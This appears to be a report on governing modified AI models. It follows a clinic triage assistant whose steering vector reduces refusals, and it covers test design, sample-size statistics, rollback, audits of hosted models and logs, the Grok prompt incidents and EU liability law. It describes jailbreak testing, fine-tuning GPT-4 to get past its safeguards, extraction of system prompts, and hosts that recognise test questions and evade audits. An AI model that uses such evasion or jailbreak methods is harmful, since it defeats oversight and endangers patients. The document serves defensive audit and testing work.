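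FDA device rules already handle a milder version of this problem by allowing a plan to include local and automatic changes if it describes them in advance. The clinics could likewise fix the permitted configurations and the rule for choosing between them in advance. The assistant could then change from one request to the next without running in an untested configuration.

### The clinics' plan

The plan below uses invented numbers, which clinicians would have to set in practice.

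| Item | Permitted setting |
|---|---|
| Behaviour sought | Needless refusals of medication questions fall from 30% to 10% or less |
| Behaviour to keep | The assistant refuses to help with drug misuse and sends emergencies to a nurse |
| Base model and system prompt | One version of each, identified by a hash |
| Steering vector | One file, identified by a hash, applied at layer 40 of 80 |
| Steering strength (α) | 0, −0.5 or −1.0 |
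| When steering runs | Only when a classifier identifies a medication question |
| Adapter | On or off. Staff may retrain it every three months on notes from the same clinics, with a new name for each version |

The plan lists separate strengths instead of a range because side effects don't always grow steadily with α. Tests at 0 and −1.0 would not show that −0.7 was safe. Three strengths and an optional adapter make six configurations. One is the unmodified assistant, so staff must test the other five. These include the vector and adapter together, because the adapter changes the activations to which the software adds the vector.

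To choose the normal strength, staff could follow Goyal and Daumé, who picked the value that gave the largest gap between harmless requests answered and harmful requests answered on 100 validation examples. Ding and colleagues, who also fix the strength before testing, add a rule for when several strengths score about equally well: the tester prefers a strength whose neighbours also score well to an isolated peak. They judged strengths only by the intended effect, which would be a poor choice for a vector that acts on refusals.

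Each new vector or adapter must then pass these tests:

| Test | Prompts | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Needless refusals | 500 real medication questions | At most 10% refused |
| General ability | 500 questions on medicine and dose arithmetic | With 95% confidence, less than 3 points worse than the unmodified assistant |
| Emergencies | 3,000 descriptions of urgent symptoms | No missed referral |
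| Plain harmful requests | 300 requests | No harmful answer |
| Jailbreaks | 100 harmful requests, each with 25 jailbreaks | With 95% confidence, an average increase in harmful answers below 3 points, and no increase above 10 points for any single jailbreak |

Staff should run the harmful requests with the vector on, even if the classifier would normally leave it off. The classifier will sometimes mistake a request about misusing a drug for an ordinary medication question and turn the vector on. Staff should also repeat the tests in every language that many patients use.

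The 500-question sets and the 25 jailbreaks match the sizes in Goyal and Daumé's experiment. The limit for any single jailbreak follows Ding and colleagues, who judge robustness by the worst result because an average can hide it. On a refusal task with Llama 2 13B Chat, contrastive activation addition kept 95% of its control score on average when the prompts changed, but only 64% in the worst case, when the text was encoded in Base64. In this comparison, Ding and colleagues tested two steering methods on four models, and none of the eight combinations passed all three of their checks (control, general ability and robustness).

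The clinics' vector would probably fail the jailbreak test. The simplest method lowered safety under jailbreaks by 15 to 28 points in Goyal and Daumé's models, far more than the 3 points allowed here. The clinics could try a weaker vector, or add an input filter and test the assistant with it on. If neither worked, they would have to go back to improving the system prompt. Goyal and Daumé warn that tuning a vector on the jailbreaks it failed may not protect against new attacks. If the clinics tried this anyway, the test would have to use different jailbreaks from the tuning.

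### Approval, rollback and a new base model

The engineer who builds a vector should not also approve it. A clinician responsible for safety could sign the plan before testing starts, and then each release. Moving between approved strengths would need only a log entry. A new vector or a retrained adapter would need the full set of tests. A different layer, a strength of −1.5 or a new medical topic would need a new version of the plan.

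European medicines rules are similar. Williams and colleagues explain that a manufacturer can notify the authority of a minor change to a licensed drug but needs approval before making a major one. If the clinics' assistant is high-risk under the AI Act, the clinics should include the plan in their first conformity assessment. They would then have a good argument that changes within the plan were foreseen and so are not substantial modifications, though the Commission has not yet confirmed that reading.

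To make rollback possible, the clinics should save each approved configuration as a complete set, including the system prompt and filters. Turning off a vector restores a tested assistant only if everything else matches the tested configuration. Any nurse or engineer on duty should be able to return to the last safe configuration without waiting for a meeting, and one missed emergency should be enough reason to do it. The software should also end open conversations during a rollback, because the model's earlier answers remain in its input and those produced under the faulty vector could still influence what a patient is told after the vector is off.

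A change of base model needs special care because the old vector may load without an error even though its numbers mean something different in the new model. A vector of 8,192 numbers can be added to any model whose activations have 8,192 numbers. The serving software should check the base model's hash and block any vector or adapter made for another version. Staff would then test the new model without modifications, since it may no longer refuse too many questions. If it still does, they must compute a new vector, choose the layer and strength again, retrain the adapter and repeat every test.

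### What the sample sizes show

Suppose that an assistant gives a harmful answer to a proportion p of some type of request. If staff test n independent requests of that type, the chance that they see no failures is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a model fails on 1% of prompts, a test of 100 prompts will show no failures about 37% of the time, because 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.37. With 300 prompts, that chance falls to about 5%, so staff who see no failures can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1%. When a test shows no failures, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of prompts.

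A rate of 1% may still be far too high. If 2,000 patients a month describe an emergency, the assistant would fail to refer 20 of them. The plan therefore uses 3,000 emergency descriptions, which would bring the upper limit down to about 0.1%, or two patients a month.

With one failure in 300 prompts, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%. Staff would have needed at least 473 prompts with only one failure to get it below 1%. They should decide on the number of prompts beforehand, because the stated confidence no longer holds if they keep adding prompts until the result looks good enough.

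The general-ability test compares the model with and without the vector, so it needs a different calculation. Suppose the model answers 25 of the 500 questions correctly only without the vector, and 15 only with it. The vector has reduced the score by 10 correct answers, or 2 percentage points, but with 95% confidence the true loss could be as high as 4.1 points. This exceeds the 3-point margin, so the vector fails. With 500 questions, a vector can pass only if it causes very little loss or changes few answers.

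These calculations depend on independent prompts, and the jailbreak test does not have them. It contains 2,500 prompts but only 25 jailbreaks, and if a jailbreak works on one harmful request it will probably work on others. If results for the same jailbreak have a correlation of 0.1, the test is worth only about

2,500 / (1 + 99 × 0.1) ≈ 229

independent prompts. Adding more jailbreaks would improve the test more than adding more harmful requests. The same caution applies to the emergency descriptions. If staff write 100 and have a model reword each one 30 times, they will have 3,000 prompts but much less evidence than the number suggests.

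A pass is also weaker evidence of safety when engineers have tried several vectors to get it. A vector with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 prompts without a failure. If engineers try ten such vectors, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The clinics should record every attempt, including failures, and use new prompts for the final test.

The grader can make mistakes too. Most teams use another model to decide which answers are harmful. If that model misses one harmful answer in five, finding no harmful answers on 300 prompts supports an upper limit of about 1.2% on the rate of harmful answers, instead of 1%. Clinicians should check a sample of the answers that the grader passed.

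### What a fixed set of prompts cannot show

A clean result applies only to requests like those in the test. If the clinics collected their medication questions in summer, the set may contain little about flu medicines. It may also contain only single questions, while a worried patient might exchange 30 messages with the assistant. Adding more questions of the same kind would not fix either problem.

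Attackers are harder to test for because they search for failures. Suppose one wording in 10,000 gets past the assistant's safeguards. A test with 300 random wordings would find no such wording 97% of the time, but an attacker who tried 10,000 would have a 63% chance of finding at least one. The 1% limit describes ordinary use and offers little reassurance about a determined attacker. To test for such an attacker, the clinics need people or software that adapt their attacks to the assistant's answers.

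A fixed set of prompts also becomes less useful over time. Engineers learn which questions cause trouble, and a published set may end up in the training data of the next base model. The clinics could keep half of their prompts to compare versions and replace the other half every three months with questions from recent conversations. They would also need to keep checking a sample of real answers after release.

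### Who should hold the plan

The plan should be held by whoever can see the modification, test it on the real task and stop it. When the clinics run a downloaded model, only they can do all three. If they license a finished triage product, the vendor is better placed to hold the plan, because it has the original tests and can spread their cost over many customers. The vendor's plan could let each clinic choose from a list of tested strengths, much as the FDA allows local changes under a manufacturer's plan. If the clinics use a closed model through a hosted interface, prompting will usually be the most accessible and effective method, as Goyal and Daumé note. The clinics would then hold a plan for the prompt, and the host would have to tell them when the base model changed.

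The developer knows the model best, and its evidence could support the clinics' plan without replacing it. Williams and colleagues suggest that a modifier could sometimes meet its duties by showing that the modified model stays within the developer's safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. This would save a lot of repeated work, but the developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to have made a safety case for medical triage.

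A small clinic might struggle to write 3,000 emergency descriptions or find a statistician. A professional body could maintain a shared set of tests, keep some of them secret, and run them for its members. That seems more realistic than expecting every clinic to develop the skills of a device manufacturer.

### What developers can permit, check and withdraw

Developers can limit modifications before deployers make them. A host could offer steering only within tested strengths, or test each customer's adapter before loading it. Williams and colleagues suggest other controls, such as capping fine-tuning at 10% of the original training compute, or refusing customers who have broken the rules before (which would require a shared register). They also suggest that developers leave a safety margin when they assess a model, to allow for modifications that customers are likely to make.

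Some developers were already doing part of this in early 2025. According to Williams and colleagues, Anthropic said it monitored use for violations of its terms, Google DeepMind included buffers in its capability assessments, and OpenAI limited the rate of fine-tuning and prohibited attempts to bypass its safety features. OpenAI has since closed self-serve fine-tuning to new customers.

Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* is a recent and unusually detailed example of rules for adapters. Apple let app developers train LoRA adapters for the language model built into its devices. Anyone in its paid developer programme could download the training tools after accepting the terms, and could train and test an adapter locally without further permission. To deploy the adapter in an app, the account holder had to ask Apple for an entitlement, a permission tied to the developer's account. Apple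 told developers to use a standard evaluation for every adapter on every model version and to test for safety, but let them design those tests.

Each adapter worked with only one version of the base model. Crosley quotes Apple's documentation, which warns that an app will produce an error if it runs on a device without a compatible adapter. One developer described such a failure on the Apple Developer Forums in 2025, after training an adapter with Apple's current tools on a test version of macOS. Such errors are inconvenient, but for a medical assistant they are much safer than an old adapter that loads without warning on a new model. The disadvantage is that an app that supports several model versions needs a separate adapter for each, at about 160 megabytes apiece, and its developer has to train and test them all.

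Apple then stopped supporting adapters from version 27 of its operating systems onwards, according to a reply in *Adapter Training Toolkit*, a thread on its developer forum. A clinic that had built its service on an Apple adapter would have had to replace the adapter, perhaps with a prompt, and test the result before updating its devices. A change plan should therefore include a fallback in case the developer stops allowing a modification.

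### Why most controls end with a download

The table shows what becomes of each control when a deployer runs the weights on its own machines.

| Control | Hosted model | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded settings | The host's software rejects values outside the limits | The deployer can remove the limits |
| Review of adapters | The host can test an adapter before loading it | The developer may never see the adapter |
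| Customer checks | The host can check before granting access and again later | The developer can check once, before the download, but others may pass on copies |
| Licence terms | The host can enforce them by closing an account | The terms still apply, but the developer must discover a breach and go to court |
| Withdrawal of access | The host can act at once | Existing copies keep working |

A developer's control over which adapters and steering vectors are used depends less on where the model's weights are than on who controls the software that runs them. Apple's model runs on customers' devices, but Apple can still decide which adapters load because it controls the operating system. The clinics run vLLM on their own servers, so the developer of their base model cannot do this. That developer can still study likely modifications before release and publish safe limits for them, and it can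 decide not to release the weights.

Hosting does not guarantee control either. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4 through OpenAI's own interface to follow harmful instructions. Their method got past checks on the training data and on the model's inputs and outputs.

### Duties on deployers, duties on developers, or guidance

Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI consider how EU and UK policymakers could respond. One option is to place duties directly on those who modify models, such as registering, documenting their changes, testing the result and reporting incidents. A regulator could then act against a company that removed a model's safeguards, without relying on the developer. Well-meaning deployers would also know their legal duties.

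The main objection is that too many companies would be involved. Microsoft's hosted OpenAI service, which allows modifications, grew from about 1,000 customer organisations to 18,000 during 2023. Compliance costs would burden small companies most, and some would leave the market or ignore the rules. There may also be too few experts, in which case safety cases would get worse as more companies had to produce them.

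Regulators could instead require developers to reduce the risks of later modifications. Developers are fewer and richer than deployers, and some already use the necessary controls. But a regulator might then have no power over a deployer that bypassed those controls, and a developer could set up a subsidiary to do the forbidden fine-tuning. Developers might also protect themselves by banning useful modifications. To monitor customers, they might have to store conversations for long periods, which would seriously invade privacy when the conversations are about patients' health. Many of these duties would be impractical for downloaded models.

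Voluntary guidance avoids most of these drawbacks, and policymakers could use it to try out requirements before making them law. Williams and colleagues would advise deployers to choose models with good documentation and a way to report incidents, to update that documentation after a change, and to investigate before release if they suspect a change has increased risk. Guidance might also influence what courts regard as reasonable care, but careless and malicious deployers can ignore it.

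They recommend combining the options: guidance now, duties on developers wherever governments regulate foundation models, and duties on a small group of deployers if harm continues. They acknowledge that verified cases of harm from modified models are "surprisingly scarce", which supports waiting. But they point out that it is hard to prove that a modification caused a particular harm. Unless deployers have to record their modifications, verified cases may remain scarce however much harm occurs, so record-keeping is a sensible duty to introduce early.

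Their proposed test for deployer duties would apply only if the original model was already regulated. A deployer would then be covered if it intentionally or knowingly made a significant change to the model's safeguards, or had other reasons to believe that its change could create an unacceptable risk. A covered deployer would have to register and show either that the risk remained acceptable or that it had taken effective measures to reduce it.

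If the clinics' base model were regulated, their vector would probably meet this test, because they built it to change refusals. The JSON vector that Xiong and colleagues studied might not, because a deployer could install it without knowing that it weakened safeguards. Deployers would then have a reason not to test their changes, as they would under a strict reading of the AI Act's definition. Regulators could close this gap by treating published research as a reason to believe that a type of modification is risky, or by requiring a basic safety test for every change to a model in a sensitive use.

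The requirement that the original model be regulated is a bigger problem for patients. It makes sense for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, which depend largely on how capable the model is. But a triage assistant's danger comes mostly from how it is used, and a less capable model that misses a heart attack can be as deadly as an advanced one. The clinics' duties should therefore depend on the medical use, and clinics should meet them through the change plan. A recipe site that steered the same model could reasonably rely on guidance.

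## Finding out what is running

Suppose patients begin to complain that the clinics' assistant has become careless about painkillers. Staff need to find out whether its behaviour has changed, which part of the system changed it, and who made the change. They can detect a change by repeating old questions and comparing the answers. They usually need access to the inside of the system to trace the change to a prompt, a vector or a new base model, and they need records to trace it to a person.

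### Why answers alone cannot reveal the cause

A deployed assistant's answers depend on its weights, later training, hidden instructions, retrieved documents, activation edits, logit changes and sampling settings. Camargo uses the term "Inference Attribution Problem" for the difficulty of tracing behaviour to its source, and proves that two systems that differ internally can produce exactly the same results.

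For example, a patient asks whether ibuprofen is safe to take with a blood-pressure tablet, and the answer can begin only with "Sorry" or "Usually".

| | "Sorry" | "Usually" |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 80% | 20% |
| Amount a runtime policy adds to the logit | ln(0.4/0.8) = −0.69 | ln(0.6/0.2) = 1.10 |
| Base model with the policy | 40% | 60% |
| Retrained model with no policy | 40% | 60% |

Adding −0.69 to a word's logit halves its weight in the softmax, and adding 1.10 triples it. Applied to two words with probabilities of 80% and 20%, these changes give 40% and 60%, which already add up to 100%, so the softmax does not rescale them. An auditor could not tell the systems apart even with a million answers from each.

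The general proof has the same steps. If the base model gives word w the probability P(w) and the target is Q(w), the policy adds

s(w) = ln(Q(w) / P(w))

to each logit. Since P(w) × e^s(w) = Q(w), the served probabilities equal the target. A different model whose own probabilities are Q, running without a policy, matches it exactly.

The proof assumes that the base model gives some probability to every word in the target. A softmax always does, but sampling settings that discard unlikely words can break the assumption. The proof also assumes that the auditor sees only outputs, and it deals with one context at a time. A policy that imitates another model in every conversation would need that model's probabilities at every step, which in practice means running the other model.

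Real policies are usually simpler and leave patterns. A fixed bias on "Sorry" multiplies the word's odds by the same factor in every conversation. An auditor who had the base model and the served probabilities could look for that constant factor. Finding it would make a bias the most likely explanation, though someone could in theory have trained the same pattern into the weights. The result limits what an auditor can prove from answers alone, but an auditor can still look for evidence. Camargo does not claim that any major provider secretly steers its models in this way.

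*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) shows how much an auditor gains from privileged access. When a model picks words at random, its choices depend on a starting number called a seed. If the provider shares the seed, an auditor can rerun the request on a trusted copy of the model, and more than 98% of tokens match exactly. Small rounding differences between machines account for the rest. With this test, 300 tokens were enough to distinguish the original model almost perfectly from one compressed to 4 bits per weight. A second test, which compares condensed activations, needs only two tokens.

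Using both tests might help to locate a change. A steering vector alters the activations, so the activation test should detect it. A logit bias leaves the activations for a given text unchanged, so a model with one should pass the activation test and fail the token test. Karvonen and colleagues did not report testing steering. They warn that how the provider chose the words cannot be inferred from matching activations.

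Cryptographic proofs could remove the need to trust the provider, but they are far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes about 44 minutes per token for a seven-billion-parameter model.

### Testing a hosted model from outside

A clinic that uses a hosted model normally has neither the seed nor the activations. It can still test for change, because each model favours certain choices when asked to pick a random number or colour. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) use these tendencies to audit relays, companies that resell access to other firms' models. They ask a relay five such questions 50 times each and compare the counts with 1,000 answers per question from a trusted source.

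Each question yields a p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least that large if the two sources behave identically. The test combines the five values:

T = (1/5) Σ tan[π(½ − pⱼ)]

One revealing question can outweigh four uninformative ones. If four p-values are 0.5 and the fifth is 0.001, T is about 64, which gives a combined p-value of 0.005. This is below the usual cut-off of 0.05, so the relay fails.

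Other tests monitor a single endpoint, the address to which customers send requests, for changes over time. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends the letter "x" and records the probabilities that the host reports for the first token of the reply. Only 23% of the endpoints the team could reach through the gateway OpenRouter report such probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents a test that needs only text. It searches for prompts on which the model is almost evenly split between two first words, because even a tiny change to the model then noticeably shifts how often each word appears.

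Leshin, Shah and colleagues compare answers to a fixed set of prompts every few hours (*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, 2026). Zhu, Ye and colleagues ask 100 ordinary questions and check whether the answers look typical of a local copy of the model (*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, 2025).

| Test | What the tester needs | Requests per test | Result | Cost |
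|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices | Text, and a trusted source of the same model | 250 | Over 99.5% of verdicts correct for each of four models | $0.003 to $0.048 per test |
| First-token probabilities | Probabilities from the host | 10 | AUC 0.92 | $0.14 a year at one request an hour |
| Evenly split prompts | Text | 15 | AUC 0.90 | $2.20 a year, testing hourly |
| Fixed prompts over time | Text | 800 | Caught every change but one at the next test | Not reported |
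| Ordinary questions | Text, and a local copy of the model | 100 | Caught hidden jailbreak prompts but not 8-bit compression | Not reported |

AUC is the chance that a test scores a changed model higher than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The two AUC figures come from different sets of models, so they are only roughly comparable.

A clinic that ran the random-choice test every day would pay at most about $18 a year for any of those four models, but at a 5% error rate it would also get about 18 false alarms. Leshin and colleagues reduce false alarms by accumulating evidence over several tests before they declare a change. This slows detection, and their system needed 18 tests to detect a small change in temperature.

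The evenly split prompts have a similar weakness, because three answers to such a prompt will all begin with the same word a quarter of the time by chance. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues therefore averaged over five prompts and, on live endpoints, counted only shifts that lasted at least four days. They found eight such shifts on 53 endpoints in 23 days. One host confirmed in its public changelog that it had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one.

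Hosts are often less forthcoming. The earlier study monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to open-weight models. When Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues asked four hosts about some of the changes, two did not reply and two said they could not share details.

An alarm also gives little information about its cause. When Leshin and colleagues flagged a change at the host Parasail, the company explained that a machine had broken down and it had switched hardware providers. Miao and colleagues kept the model the same and changed only its settings. Instructions about the style or format of answers made DeepSeek Flash fail in at least 99% of tests. Claude Sonnet 5.5 failed at most 31% of the time under minor changes such as a neutral system prompt. A clinic that treated every failure as proof of a substituted model would accuse many honest hosts.

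These tests can miss changes that matter to patients. If a vendor steers its model only when someone asks about medication, test prompts such as the letter "x" or questions about colours will never switch the vector on. Staff also need to repeat their own medical questions. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* suggests setting a threshold for each use. In its urgent-care example, a change counts if the recommendation rate moves by more than 10 percentage points. A threshold keeps staff from investigating trivial shifts.

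Lightly trained adapters are hard to detect too. In the test based on first-token probabilities, one step of LoRA training moved a small model's weights about 3,000 times less than one step of full fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues trained their adapters more heavily and could detect them within one pass through 500 examples, so an adapter trained enough to be useful may be easier to find than the first result suggests.

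A dishonest host may recognise test questions and send them to the genuine model, or mix answers from two models to make the substitution harder to detect (*Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, 2025). Zhu and colleagues use ordinary questions partly because they are harder to recognise as tests.

Buyers of cut-price access have good reason to suspect that they are not getting the model they paid for. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, tested 24 endpoints at three unofficial resellers, and 11 failed an identity check. On a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google's interface and about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues caution that a fingerprint matching another model suggests substitution but does not prove it.

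### The change to Grok's prompt

Outsiders depend heavily on a company's own records to learn why a chatbot's behaviour has changed. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. Users could see the change, but only xAI could look for the cause.

xAI's statement, reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, blamed an unauthorised change to the bot's system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI had a code review process for prompt changes, and whoever made this one had circumvented it. The company did not disclose who that was, according to Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025).

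xAI then published Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and invited the public to comment on every change. It also promised checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and a team to watch for incidents around the clock. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* points out that xAI had already blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources.

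The public record proved incomplete within two months. In July 2025 Grok produced antisemitic posts, and xAI blamed a prompt that included a line about not being afraid to offend politically correct people. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, found that this line was missing from the published history. xAI was copying prompts to GitHub by hand, and Willison recommended automatically publishing each new prompt when it went live.

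Another unexplained change followed in November. For *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026) had been asking chatbots to rate the scientific credibility of an ethnonationalist claim from 0 to 100. Within two weeks, Grok 4's average rating on the web rose from 33 to 71, while its rating through the developer interface stayed at about 25, so a tester who checked only the developer interface would have missed the change. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, had reposted a message about an update to Grok's prompts, but the company issued no official documentation.

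Publishing a prompt doesn't prove that the company is using it, and a review process achieves little if an employee can skip it. A safer design would make the server reject any prompt that lacks electronic signatures from both its author and a reviewer. The server could also publish each prompt as it loads, so the public copy would stay up to date.

### What a configuration record should hold

Camargo proposes a deployment manifest with separate hashes for the model, the system prompt, the retrieval sources, the activation edits, the logit changes and the sampling settings. An auditor could use it to check whether anything had changed since the last evaluation. The clinics would also need the files themselves, because a hash can identify a steering vector but cannot recreate it. A fuller record might look like this:

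| Part of the record | What the clinics should keep |
|---|---|
| Base model | Version, hash and any compression |
| Text inputs | Full system prompt and the version of any document collection |
| Steering | Vector file, hash, layer, strength and the rule that switches it on |
| Adapter | File and hash as well as its name |
| Outputs | Token biases, sampling settings and filters |
| Serving system | Software version and type of hardware |
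| Approval | Who wrote, tested, approved and installed the change, with times and test results |
| Each request | Time, configuration identifier, any overrides and the random seed |

Each request needs its own entry because a daily snapshot would miss any overrides. The configuration identifier would do a similar job to a vehicle's RXSWIN, but would change with every edit. If staff keep the seed, they can later rerun the request behind a disputed answer and expect a close match.

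The record should also make tampering visible. Each entry can include the hash of the one before it:

hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

Altering an entry from March would change every hash after it. An employee with enough access could recompute the whole chain, so the clinics should send the latest hash to an outside organisation every day.

### Attestation by hardware

A host could keep a perfect record of one configuration while running another. Attestation makes this harder because the processor itself signs a statement about the software it has loaded. The software runs in a trusted execution environment, a part of the machine that even its operator cannot read or alter. At launch, the processor computes a hash of the software and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The clinics can check the signature and compare the hash with that of software an auditor has approved.

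Language models also run on graphics processors, which need the same protection. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system in which the main processor and the graphics processor each produce a report, and the graphics processor releases its encryption keys only after the checks succeed. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts the slowdown from encrypting traffic between the two processors at under 7% for a Llama model with eight billion parameters and near zero for one with 70 billion.

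Camargo would extend the signed statement to everything that shapes the answers:

R = Sign(H(θ), H(I), H(S), H(C), t)

The hashes cover the model's weights (θ), runtime policy (I), sampling settings (S) and serving code (C), and t is the time. The clinics could use the hashes to see which layers had changed, which no test of the answers can reliably show.

An ordinary attestation describes the software at launch, so it must be extended to cover later changes. A server that loads a steering vector or swaps an adapter after launch would still show the same launch hash. The approved program must therefore hash every such file as it loads it and add the hash to the attestation. Someone also has to inspect the program, since a hash of unknown code proves very little. All of this can be done without revealing the model's weights.

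*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) adds that the strength of the evidence depends on the design of the trusted environment, an up-to-date list of approved software and trust in the chipmaker. Even a flawless attestation would show only that the declared configuration ran. If the clinics declared a vector that made the assistant easier to jailbreak, the configuration would still pass. Attestation also doesn't show who approved the vector, so the clinics still need the record of approvals.

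### What the law already requires

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under Article 12, the logs must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Providers must also describe relevant changes over the system's life in their technical documentation, which they must keep for ten years. These duties take effect only when the other high-risk rules do.

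Article 12 does not mention prompts, vectors or steering strengths. But a log without them could hardly show when a substantial modification took place, so the clinics should include them. They should also keep the configuration history for much longer than six months, because a patient may discover only years later that the assistant missed something. Storing it separately from the conversations would let them delete health data on time without losing the history. The history may also matter in court, where judges can order companies to disclose evidence.

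Users are entitled to much less. The Act generally requires a chatbot's provider to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. It gives them no general right to see the system prompt or to learn that someone has steered the model.

Camargo finds only a little help in related rules. The AI Act's ban on manipulative techniques applies when they distort behaviour and cause harm under specific conditions, which a slight shift in wording may not meet. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to be transparent about how they recommend content, but Camargo treats it as a model for future rules on chatbots. Advertising guidance from the US Federal Trade Commission is more relevant because it emphasises disclosing commercial ties that could affect how consumers understand a recommendation. If a drug company paid the clinics to make their assistant favour its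 painkiller, that guidance would be a good reason to tell patients.

### Disclosure to the public or to auditors

Willison's discovery is a good argument for publishing prompts. No one had hired him to compare xAI's explanation with its public files, and an official auditor might not have thought to do it. Willison also quotes xAI's own reason for openness, that users should be able to see what the company is asking Grok to do. A Verge report, *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*, found that xAI and Anthropic were at the time among the few major AI companies it checked that had made their prompts public.

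Companies can object that a prompt is a trade secret, since writing and testing a good one takes work. But users have repeatedly tricked chatbots into revealing their prompts, so this protection is weak. Microsoft told its Bing chatbot not to disclose its internal name, Sydney, but users got the chatbot to reveal it. The objection is stronger for vectors and adapters, which users cannot extract by asking. The clinics also have a privacy reason to withhold their adapter, which might reveal details from the patient notes used to train it.

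Security is a more serious objection. If the clinics published their vector, an attacker could combine it with the same open-weight model, rebuild much of the assistant privately and search for jailbreaks without anyone noticing. Researchers have also used token probabilities to work out proprietary details of a model's design. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues acknowledge this risk but want more hosts to provide the probabilities because they make monitoring cheap. Keeping the clinics' vector secret would not fix its weaknesses, though, and would keep out researchers who might report them.

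Auditors can examine the files and logs under a duty of confidentiality, which answers most of these objections. But they usually visit only at intervals, the company may be paying them, and the public has to trust their conclusions. Grok's prompt changed in the middle of the night, and an annual audit would have been little help to the people reading its replies the next day.

The clinics could divide the material according to these risks. They would publish the system prompt, a plain description of each vector and adapter, and the date and hash of every change. Auditors would also see the files, the request logs and the failed tests. Outsiders could notice an unexplained change, and auditors could check that the files they were given matched the published hashes. A hash can reveal a short setting, because anyone can hash the three permitted steering strengths and see which one matches.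 The clinics could prevent this by adding a long random number before hashing and giving that number only to the auditors.

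## Liability for defects under European product law

A patient who takes blood-pressure tablets asks the clinics' assistant whether she can take ibuprofen for a fortnight. The assistant tells her that she can, and she ends up in hospital with damaged kidneys. Under fault-based liability, she would have to prove that somebody was careless. Strict liability instead requires her to prove that a product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. The manufacturer then has to pay even if it took all reasonable care. The usual justification is that the manufacturer profits from the product and can spread the cost of accidents over everyone who buys it.

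Europe has had strict liability for defective goods since 1985. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 law and expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product, whether customers download it or use it over the internet. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that the public can rightly expect. Warning users that an AI assistant can make mistakes would not be enough to make an unsafe assistant safe.

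### When and where the new rules apply

The directive covers products that reach the market, or that a business first uses, from 9 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", while the old law covers only products from before that date, so neither would have covered a product released on that day. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the wording to "after 8 December".

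If the clinics launched their assistant in 2025, it stays under the 1985 rules, which do not mention software. But a substantially modified product counts as a new one, and if the modification is a software update, the product counts as new from when the update is made. A steering vector added in January 2027 could therefore bring the assistant under the new directive. The old rules would still govern the developer's liability for a base model released in 2025.

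Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and many look likely to miss the deadline. In late summer, the law firm Reed Smith found that three states had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve had draft laws, seven were at an earlier stage and five had made no visible progress (*EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026). Germany has since passed its law, which applies from 9 December, according to Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), an article on a German technology site. Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament on 4 December (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).

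Delays in passing national laws matter to patients because a directive binds states and generally does not bind companies directly. A patient in a country that has not passed its new law could not normally rely on the directive against a clinic, although courts there must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allows.

States may not make the rules stricter or looser except where the directive permits it. It lets them differ on the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. Finland will continue to exclude this defence, while Germany keeps it for most products. Reed Smith also found that Finland and Sweden had drafted an easier test for one of the presumptions that help claimants, and a court may have to decide whether the directive allows this.

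### Whether wrong advice is a defect in software

The patient's claim could fail at the start because, under Recital 13 of the directive, information is not a product and liability does not extend to the content of digital files such as e-books. Wagner (2026), a law professor, concludes in *Schriftliche Stellungnahme*, an opinion for the German parliament, that strict liability does not cover grossly wrong medical advice from a chatbot, even if it injures someone.

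Wagner relies on a 2021 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. A newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours when the author meant minutes, and a reader was hurt. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. Wagner thinks this is the right result for chatbots too, because a test for defects is poorly suited to weighing free expression against other rights.

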